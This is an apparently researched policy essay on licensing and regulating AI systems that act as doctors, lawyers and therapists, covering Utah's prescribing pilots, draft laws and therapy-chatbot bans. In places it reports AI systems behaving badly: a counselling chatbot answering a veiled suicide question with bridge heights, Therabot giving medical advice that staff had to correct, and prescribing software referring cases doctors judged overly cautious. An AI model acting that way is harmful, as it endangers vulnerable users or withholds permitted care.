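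Friedman's exception for third parties matters more for software than it did for doctors. A certificate works by informing the customer, so a top rating for a chemistry system would help a customer who wants to make a poison choose a capable system.

### The same error in every copy

Unlike copies of a model, which share the same faults, doctors make different mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 doctors each see 100 patients a year with a sudden, severe headache, and that each patient has a 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis, independently of the others. About 5,000 of the 100,000 patients will get a wrong diagnosis. Because the errors are independent, the total will vary little from year to year, falling between about 4,865 and 5,135 in 95 years out of 100.

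Suppose that one AI system sees all 100,000 patients. In a normal year it gets 2% of them wrong, or 2,000. But each year there is a 5% chance that an update introduces a fault that nobody notices, and then it gets 30% wrong, or 30,000. Its average is 0.95 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 30,000 = 3,400 errors a year, about a third fewer than the doctors make. In a bad year, though, it makes six times as many as they do. An authority that looked only at the average would approve the system and overlook the bad year, which is the main thing it has to prepare for.

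Second opinions from AI also work less well. If two doctors each see all the patients and err independently, both will be wrong about only 250 of them. Asking a model the same question again catches random slips, but not a fault the model learned in training. A second opinion from another company may not help either if both companies built on the same open-weight model.

Real doctors are less independent than the ones in this example. They read the same textbooks and find the same cases hard, so they sometimes all make the same mistake, and correcting it may take a generation. A company can correct a model everywhere at once. Suppose someone checks 100 of the system's diagnoses every day. Normally about two will be wrong, but after the bad update about 30 will be, an increase that is easy to notice. If the company restores the old version after one day, the fault will have affected around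 80 patients instead of 30,000.

This depends on knowing the right diagnosis within a day, but it may not become clear for months. Rare faults also take longer to detect. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a daily check of 100 diagnoses will include such a patient about once every ten days, and one wrong answer wouldn't look unusual.

Most of the checking of doctors happens before they start to practise, but for software it makes more sense to put much of the effort after release, through continuous checks, a duty to report faults and the power to order a company to return to an earlier version. An authority would also need to know which base model each product uses, so that it could tell when a fault in one product also affected others built on the same model. How this would work for medical systems depends on medical device law as well as the law of professions.

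### Licences for the engineers

Doctors are careful partly because they could lose their licence, and with it their livelihood. Withdrawing approval from a program threatens only the company that sells it. Licensing the people who build AI systems is one way to restore the personal threat. Sharma proposes this in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), where she calls it professionalisation, and develops the idea at length in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025).

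Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. A body of AI engineers would set the training, entry requirements and code of practice, and could fine engineers or revoke their licences. People harmed by an AI system could sue its engineers for malpractice. Because even careful work can turn out badly, courts would judge the engineers by customary care, that is, by whether they followed their profession's accepted practice.

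Sharma argues that customers and regulators can't see inside an AI system, and that safeguards added at the end are fairly easy to get around. Engineers make the decisions that matter, but they work for companies that reward speed. A licensed engineer could refuse to skip a safety check and cite the profession's code. Sharma's example is the AI tools for COVID-19 that developers rushed out in 2020. They produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and deployed some in four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how the tools were trained and tested, and a review of 62 systems found none fit for clinical use.

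In Britain, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman argued for something similar in the Law Gazette in late 2023. They would regulate anyone paid to develop AI systems, whatever their job title or degree, as Britain already does with many finance roles. They answer the objection that this would hold back growth by arguing that Britain's lawyers and accountants sell their services abroad partly because regulation guarantees a minimum standard.

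Bryan Choi, a legal scholar whom Sharma discusses, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and its members don't agree on good practice. Sharma replies that every profession began with crude rules against the worst conduct, and that agreement comes from organising the profession. This is a good answer for the COVID tools, where the mistakes were elementary, but a weaker one for faults that nobody yet knows how to prevent, such as a model giving opposite advice to two people with nearly the same symptoms. Under a standard of customary care, an engineer who followed accepted practice would not be liable for such a fault, and the patient would get no compensation.

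The proposal would also create another board run by the profession it regulates. Sharma acknowledges the danger of protectionism but thinks that licensing companies or products would be worse because it would entrench dominant firms, whereas licensed engineers could leave and start competitors. That may be true, but licensed engineers would have the same reason as the town's good lawyers to make the entry exam hard.

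I doubt any such law could reach enough of the people involved.

An American licence would bind the people at Harvey and Fireworks who adapted Kimi K3, but not Moonshot's engineers in China. Responsibility is also hard to assign to individuals. One engineer can approve the plans for a bridge, but a large team trains a model, and a fault may come from the data rather than from anyone's decision.

*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises a 2026 opinion piece that rejects licences for algorithms. The organisations that develop and deploy AI for professional work would instead have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits, keep records, provide human oversight and pay for foreseeable harm.

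### Paying for harm instead of asking permission

The last of those duties could replace prior permission. Under a pure liability rule, anyone may sell an AI expert but must compensate the people it harms. A company can sell a good product without waiting for official approval, and it decides how much to spend on safety, since it knows the product best.

Liability can also help buyers choose. Akerlof lists guarantees among the remedies for buyers' ignorance, because a guarantee moves the risk to the seller. If a company promises to cover a client's losses from a badly drafted contract, the client no longer has to judge the draft, and a company with a bad product can't afford to make the promise. Arrow imagined an ideal version for medicine, in which patients would pay according to how much the treatment helped, and so would have no reason to care that the doctor knew more than they did.

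Few companies could bear such risks alone, so they would buy insurance. Sharma expects malpractice suits to create a market for it, with employers paying the premiums, so that victims could collect even when an engineer had no money. Insurers that charged more for untested systems would give companies a reason to test them, as a regulator would. But Arrow noted that insured people have less reason to avoid losses, and that insurers often can't tell which losses were avoidable.

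Shared errors make AI harder to insure. Suppose each wrong diagnosis in the earlier example costs $10,000. An insurer of the 1,000 doctors would pay out about $50 million a year, and rarely more than $52 million. An insurer of the AI system would pay out only $34 million a year on average, but $300 million in the bad year. It would have to keep that much in reserve or cap its payouts, and a cap would leave some victims with nothing.

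Liability works worst when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Take a company worth $50 million whose chemistry system has a 1% chance each year of enabling a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than $50 million, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $5 million a year would be well worth it for society, but would cost the company ten times the loss it avoids. A law that made the company carry $10 billion of insurance would correct this, if any insurer would sell the policy. Otherwise the government has to require the safeguard in advance, which is part of the case for licensing the most advanced models.

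Some harms are also hard to trace. A patient who dies after following a chatbot's advice might have died anyway, and the family would have to show which of several companies introduced the fault. Sharma points out that American courts often dismiss suits against technology companies before plaintiffs can see any internal documents, because of liability waivers or Section 230, a law that protects online services from suits over what others post. Requiring companies to record their design decisions would help plaintiffs, but it wouldn't help a million customers who each lost $40 to bad tax advice, since hardly any of them would sue alone.

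So liability suits contract drafting fairly well, because the losses are in money, the document survives and the provider can usually pay. It suits pathogen design very badly. Medicine falls in between, since money can't undo a death and the cause is often uncertain. Governments can also combine the methods. Turner and Goodman note that British financial regulators can fine firms and ban individuals, while injured customers can still sue.

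### What a signature certifies

For now, the law in many fields avoids the question of licensing software by requiring a licensed human to sign. Lovén argues that the signature is losing its meaning. A credential certifies that its holder has scarce judgment, but the holder didn't supply that judgment if a model made the diagnosis or reviewed the contract. Because clients still need the signature and the number of people who may sign hasn't changed, a lawyer can still charge hundreds of dollars for a draft that cost a few dollars to produce.

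The signature still has value if the lawyer checks the draft and can find its mistakes. A lawyer who signs 200 drafts in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each. At that speed the client is paying for permission to use the machine, and the licensing rule has become the kind of toll Friedman complained of.

Lovén suggests several replacements. One is a narrower credential for a particular way of working with AI, much as a pilot needs a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. Another is to have auditors certify the whole workflow, including the software and the human checks. A third would make whoever signs strictly liable for the machine's errors, even if they had been careful.

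Strict liability, under which the signer pays for every error regardless of care, would give the signer a strong reason to check. But the client's protection would then come from the signer's money or insurance, and the signer's legal training would matter only if it reduced claims. A software company with enough capital could offer the same protection without employing a lawyer. A government that still required a lawyer would need another reason, such as evidence that lawyers catch errors that money cannot remedy.

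## Can an AI system be licensed to practise medicine?

No American state has licensed an AI system as a doctor. Utah has come closest, by promising not to enforce its licensing law against a company whose software renews prescriptions. It needed this workaround because the US has one system for approving medical products and another for licensing people, and software that treats patients on its own doesn't fit well into either.

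### Products and people

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical products may be sold, and federal law counts software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The maker states what the product is for, and the agency judges the evidence for that use. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a specialist looking at them. It reports only whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients.

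US states license human doctors, who need a degree, exam passes and supervised training. The licence then covers almost anything a doctor might do. FDA authorisation doesn't let a device practise medicine, because that is for the states to decide. Federal law relies on state licensing for prescription drugs, since it requires the prescription to come from a practitioner licensed to write one.

Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* explains that the FDA's framework works best for a tool with one manufacturer and a narrow task. A generative system may do hundreds of tasks and combine one company's base model with another's training and a third's plug-ins. The problem with a state licence is its breadth. A state can license a doctor broadly because doctors usually notice when a case is beyond them and refer the patient to someone else. A model that handles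 blood pressure drugs well may handle epilepsy badly and show no sign of uncertainty.

State legislatures are already regulating AI in medicine. The firm Manatt Health counted more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). Some states have banned AI from a particular field, such as therapy, while Utah chose to experiment.

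### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily exempts a company from some rules so that it can try a product under supervision. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, which offers a free health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. The state announced the agreement on 6 January 2026.

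In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company followed the agreed procedure. It also promised not to discipline the doctors named as prescribers merely for relying on the software. A prescription renewal still carries a doctor's name, but in the later stages of the pilot that doctor may know nothing about the patient.

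The agreement works like a licence, since it permits something otherwise unlawful and the office can end it at any time for any reason. However, the agreement says it is not an endorsement or approval.

Doctronic may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose. The list leaves out controlled substances, which people may abuse, and the company also removed injectable drugs. The remaining drugs differ widely in risk. They include vitamin C and ibuprofen, but also apixaban, a blood thinner, and spironolactone, a heart drug. Spironolactone can raise potassium to dangerous levels, so doctors order blood tests for patients who take it.

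A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one. Press reports at the launch gave the price as $4 per renewal, compared with $39 for a video visit with a Doctronic doctor.

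The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

These numbers are small for a safety test. If doctors found no serious error among the first 250 patients, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2%. At 100,000 renewals a year, a rate just under that would still mean harm to nearly 1,200 people. If doctors found no serious error among all 1,250 patients, the limit would fall to about 0.24%.

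The monthly checks would catch a large fault, but late. Suppose Doctronic handles 10,000 renewals a month and a bad update makes 2% of them unsafe. A 5% sample would include about 10 of the 200 unsafe renewals, enough for a careful reviewer to notice. By then, many of the 200 patients could have been taking the wrong medicine for weeks.

Doctronic hasn't reached those stages. Tanner reports that in November 2026, more than a year after the signing, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. So the Utah renewals are evidence about software that makes recommendations to a doctor, and don't yet show how it would perform alone.

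### The first five months

Utah published results from its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026, and several figures for how often doctors agreed with the software have circulated since. The software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to the state's data sheet, as reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

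The data sheet also includes a higher figure, 97%. A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A third figure, 99.2%, comes from the company's earlier comparison of its treatment plans with those of clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and doesn't measure renewals.

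The software recommended renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor accepted 655 of these and wanted more information about the other 65. The second doctor would have approved about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither doctor was ready to approve. The software referred the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, who judged about 87 of the referrals overly cautious.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent review.

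Even with independent reviewers, agreement would be a weak measure of safety. The doctors judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention dizziness and the software didn't ask, the doctor would see no sign of a problem and approve the renewal. Volunteers in the Oxford chatbot study often left out such details. Doctors who see the software's recommendation first may also be inclined to agree with it. A better test would compare the software's decisions with those of independent doctors who had interviewed a sample of the same patients without seeing its answers.

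*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page on the pilot, says that after three months the state had received no report of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the cases where its software and doctors disagreed. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

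The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that not taking medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. That 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, and a cheap renewal helps them very little. But someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets because no doctor can see them may have a stroke, and nobody will attribute it to the licensing law. Utah plans to measure whether patients get their refills on time and keep taking their medicines, which would be much better evidence for or against the pilot than the agreement rate.

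Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where doctors had thought it too cautious. That may well help patients, but the doctors would not have checked the tuned system, so the agreement rates would no longer apply. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of this sort of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it got at the start.

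### The medical board and the state

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

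The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that practising doctors had vetted the plan before the launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They also complained that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, and pointed out that the board's role is advisory. North Carolina's state board of dentists, by contrast, had been able to order competitors to stop. The office and the Utah board have since set up a joint working group.

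The state's reply is convincing about the first stage, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the later stages, when a doctor will see most renewals late or never. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on those later stages in a June letter to the board. It opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, and wants that evidence to cover whether the system misses important problems or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

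Much of the disagreement is about what the software should be compared with. The board described what a doctor ought to do at each renewal. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, software that asks eight sets of questions every time may be more thorough than current practice but still fall short of the board's ideal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and weighed the advantages against how much information prescribers ordinarily have when they renew a drug.

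Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of Mello's commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, notes that physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. A patient who renews online for years may miss an early diagnosis of another condition, though the agreement limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician. Doctors also earn fees from these visits, so they have a financial reason to want them as well as concern for their patients.

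Nobody knows who would pay if a renewal hurt someone. The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, according to the Stanford summary. Normally the doctor who signs is responsible. Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that the courts haven't decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility, mostly because they haven't been asked to. Doctronic says it carries malpractice insurance for its AI.

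### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah let software from Nolla Health prescribe acne drugs to patients who had never had them. A patient pays $4.99 a month, scans their face with an app and fills in a medical history (TechSpot, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*, 2026). The software identifies the acne, scores its severity and chooses from eight approved treatments, all applied to the skin.

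A doctor reviews only the first 100 prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy, and at a later stage most patients will get no review. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) wrongly reported that doctors must still review every case.

| Doctor's review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 prescriptions |
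| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

Nolla's software has the harder task, because it must make the diagnosis itself, yet it faces fewer checks. The state can defend this on the grounds that its mistakes are likely to do less harm. Nolla's chief executive says the drugs' side effects are limited to irritated or dry skin, while a mistake with apixaban can cause a fatal bleed or a stroke. It seems more sensible to base permissions on the harm a mistake would do than on whether the prescription is new.

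The state also dealt with two complaints about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output. Mello had found no plan for independent evaluation of Doctronic. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators along with its October pilots, which also cover more prescription renewals and physical therapy after childbirth.

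### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026 the office published a draft bill that would make some of these arrangements permanent. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out its terms. The bill sorts clinical software by what happens before a clinician decides. An assistive system only makes suggestions. A directive system acts under a written protocol, and a clinician reviews the action later. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a sandbox agreement, but hospitals could use assistive systems without one. For every AI tool, a hospital would have to put in writing which version it was running, for which patients, when a clinician must review the output and who would answer a legal claim. The state would enforce this through the hospital's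 licence.

The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician evaluating each output for the particular patient before it reaches them, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards doesn't count. Nor does review by a clinician who has too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge the one at hand. This would exclude a clinician who approved outputs the way a lawyer might sign 200 drafts a day. Doctronic and Nolla would also need a sandbox agreement for as long as they relied on later checks.

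When a system acts before a clinician reviews the action, the draft would treat anyone who controls the system as a health care provider, so a patient could sue them for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone else who can in practice configure or disable the system. The patient could recover full damages from any one of them, without having to work out which company in the supply chain introduced the fault. But a hospital that adjusted the settings might also count as a controller, which could discourage hospitals from using such systems or supervising them closely.

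If a clinician acted on an assistive system's mistake, the law would presume that the clinician had met the standard of care unless the patient showed that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error.

The draft does less for a clinician who disagrees with the software and turns out to be wrong. Researchers at Brown University gave 652 adults a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a bleed in the brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. If real juries think the same way, then unless the AI's error rate comes up in court, doctors will have a strong reason to follow the AI even when their own judgment is better, and human review would catch fewer mistakes.

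### Proposals for a licence

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and three co-authors proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 that software should earn a licence in stages, as doctors do. According to Penn's Leonard Davis Institute, the software would first take a technical exam for each skill claimed for it, then serve a supervised "residency" in selected hospitals. The licence would list its permitted tasks, the patients it could treat and how much supervision it needed. Ideally a new federal digital licensing board would run the scheme, so that companies wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. The FDA would still assess software before release.

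The residency is the best part of this plan, because software that does well on exam questions can still fail with real patients. The yearly re-examination looks too slow for products that companies may change every few weeks, unless each major update also triggers a new test. For riskier tasks under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for mistakes, with liability shifting to developers as their software gained autonomy. A company would therefore carry the least liability while its product was least proven, although in theory the clinician could step in to stop a mistake.

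The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants a much faster route. In September 2026 it published a new version of its AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the bill would let a company apply for a licence to provide care through AI, including care with no human supervision of individual cases. If the state didn't decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional two-year licence based on its own sworn statement. It would get a full licence once its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

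There is a good argument for a deadline. Officials get blamed when a product they approved hurts someone, but hardly anyone notices the patients who went untreated while an application was pending. An agency that never answers can block a product without giving a reason or facing an appeal. The act also prevents other licensing boards from restricting these services, which makes sense if those boards protect doctors' incomes.

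The automatic licence is a poor remedy for delay, though. An understaffed office would approve applications it hadn't had time to read, most likely the complicated ones. The evidence that the company should have supplied beforehand would then come from using the system on patients. A missed deadline could instead entitle the company to a small supervised trial, or to a court order forcing a decision. The bill would also make it hard to correct mistakes. Any rule that materially restricted what an AI provider could do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board that the governor appoints, and the bill would cap the damages that companies in a sandbox owe for losses such as pain.

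Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would count an AI system as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs under federal law, provided that the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system and a state has passed a law allowing it to prescribe. This would remove doubt about whether a pharmacist may fill a prescription that has no human prescriber. But the bill only changes the definition of a practitioner. It leaves supervision and liability to other laws, and it doesn't resolve how the FDA should test a system that can do hundreds of things.

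Whether insurers will pay for an AI system's work may matter as much as whether the law allows it. In October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft bill under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself. Utah would keep such systems in its regulatory sandbox.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, holds that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. But the framework it published in October 2026 would let AI systems take on clinical functions if evidence supported it and the systems kept performing well. The framework calls this "licensure", which a footnote defines as authorisation for a defined clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine. The AMA would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm. Developers would be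 liable for the design, health systems for how they used the product, and doctors for the judgment they could meaningfully exercise.

The AMA and Bressman's group would both approve particular tasks based on evidence, so their positions are closer than their slogans suggest. The Cicero Institute would instead license a company as a provider. The licence could cover all care from triage to treatment, and the physician the company names as medical director would not automatically be liable for what the software did.

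| Plan | Who examines | Who supervises | Who is liable | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's draft law, for systems that act before review | The state, through a sandbox agreement | The state, with regular audits | The developer and anyone else in control, each for the full amount | The state |
| Bressman and colleagues | The FDA, then selected hospitals | Clinicians and hospital committees | Clinician and hospital at first, developer as autonomy grows | A digital licensing board; each hospital can also switch the system off |
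| Cicero Institute | The state, or nobody if it misses the deadline | The company, with its medical director | The company, with a cap on some damages in a sandbox | The state |
| Healthy Technology Act | The FDA, after a state has authorised AI prescribing | Left to other laws | Left to other laws | The FDA or the state |
| American Medical Association | No examiner for a physician's licence; evidence for each function | Health systems and doctors | Developer, health system and doctor, each for what it controls | Authority depends on continued performance |

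In December 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors, called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions, and for clearer accountability (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The federation cannot impose its recommendations, so each state's board would have to adopt them. The boards that did would set the standard for software and judge breaches of it, as they do for doctors. But most boards have authority over people, and would probably need a new law to examine a company's product or revoke permission to use it.

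In 2024 the federation advised boards to hold doctors responsible for harm from AI tools they chose to use. That is reasonable when a doctor reads the software's suggestion and then decides. But if the software decides alone, a board has nobody to discipline except perhaps the doctor whose name is on the prescription, and Utah has promised not to discipline that doctor.

China has simpler rules for online consultations. Under trial rules that its health authorities issued in 2022, AI software may not pose as the doctor or replace the doctor in providing care, and clinics may not use AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Because a licensed doctor has to conduct the consultation, no agency has to examine the software. The doctor and the clinic remain accountable as usual, and the authorities can revoke their licences. This approach costs little to enforce and is easy to understand, but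 it ignores how good the software is. Even if a system made half as many mistakes as doctors, patients would still have to wait for a doctor.

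## Which other expert roles have been closed to AI, or opened on conditions?

American states have closed therapy to AI more clearly than any other expert role. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The rules that apply to AI in law and finance are mostly much older, and lawmakers wrote them for people and firms.

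One reason for singling out therapy is that the conversation is the treatment, so nobody else sees a chatbot's wrong answer before a suicidal person reads it. When software renews a prescription, a pharmacist still sees it before the patient takes a pill.

### Illinois's ban

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy broadly, to include any service that diagnoses, treats or improves someone's mental or behavioural health.

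The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. But the act doesn't define what counts as one violation. A company whose app has 1,000 users in Illinois could be fined up to $10 million if each user counts as a violation, but only up to $10,000, a small sum for a large company, if the whole app counts as one.

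The act also restricts licensed therapists. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent before using it to help with a recorded or transcribed session. They may let it draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. Even under supervision, they may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, detect emotions or mental states, or engage in therapeutic communication with clients. Such communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress in a professional setting, so a clinic's AI booking assistant might violate the act by comforting a caller. The act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so it's unclear how the act applies to psychiatrists.

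Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt, as long as the self-help materials don't claim to offer therapy. So a lot depends on what a company calls its product. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Ash, an app designed for mental health support, had blocked users in Illinois. Another company, Earkick, had changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". People in Illinois could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT, which wasn't designed for mental health support.

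The Illinois law was meant to protect the jobs of the state's thousands of qualified providers as well as patients, according to a statement quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). Protecting jobs is a poor reason to deny software to patients who can't find a therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office supporting a similar ban.

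### The Therabot trial

The best evidence against a complete ban comes from a Dartmouth College study, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access for four weeks to Therabot, a chatbot the team had trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

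The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, depressed participants' scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. So more than 40% of the improvement with Therabot would probably have happened anyway, but the remaining 3.5 points are a substantial benefit. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

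A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting no treatment, but it is the relevant comparison for people who can't find a therapist.

Staff in the trial read participants' conversations with Therabot. They stepped in 15 times because a participant seemed to be at risk, for example after mentioning suicide, and another 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it had given medical advice. At that rate, an app with a million users would need roughly a quarter of a million interventions. The trial therefore supports allowing a specialised chatbot with trained staff watching it, which Illinois forbids, but not letting any company sell a chatbot that nobody watches.

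In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues told chatbots they had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Noni, a chatbot on a counselling site, expressed sympathy about the job and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. A therapist would have suspected that the person was thinking of suicide. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) mentions "tragic outcomes" among people who took therapeutic advice from companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends or romantic partners.

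A law could separate these cases by requiring a trial and continuous monitoring. Illinois's act has no such route for companies and no exemption for research. A Chicago hospital that wanted to repeat the Dartmouth trial would have to argue that it wasn't offering therapy to "the public". If a ban is based on a lack of evidence, it shouldn't make that evidence harder to collect.

### The veto in California

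California's legislature passed a milder version of the Illinois act in August 2026. The votes were 40–0 in the Senate and 74–1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) would have banned advertising a companion chatbot as a therapist. It would have allowed AI to hold therapeutic conversations if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them, or if the FDA had approved or cleared the tool for that use and the tool complied with federal health privacy law. The FDA exception would have rewarded companies for producing evidence. The bill also exempted research at academic and nonprofit institutions. If an employer made therapists use a tool they couldn't control, the bill held the employer responsible instead of the therapists.

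Therapists' associations sponsored the bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) also lists a health workers' union as a sponsor. Hospitals would have had to comply with the bill, and the California Hospital Association's *2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026) gives the association's position as opposed unless amended.

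Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that Newsom objected to the restrictions as too broad, particularly the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening decisions. For example, software could have asked a patient the PHQ-9 questions, added up a score of 17 and sent it to a therapist. But it would have needed a professional's approval to tell the patient that 17 falls in the band for moderately severe depression, or to use the score to move the patient up a waiting list. The bands are public, and looking up a score in them takes no clinical skill.

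The bill would have let software, including screening tools, advise people with serious concerns to see a professional, but Newsom was probably still right about the questionnaires. His objection is weaker against the ban on advertising chatbots as therapists, which legislators could pass separately. He invited them to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgment.

He signed two bills that address some of the same issues. AB 1979 bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians, and requires health facilities to protect clinicians' independent judgment. SB 1119 applies to companion chatbots that talk to minors. It requires independent child safety audits and lets a child sue over actual harm from a violation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A company can't escape these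 duties by avoiding the word "therapy", but SB 1119 doesn't protect lonely adults.

### False licence numbers

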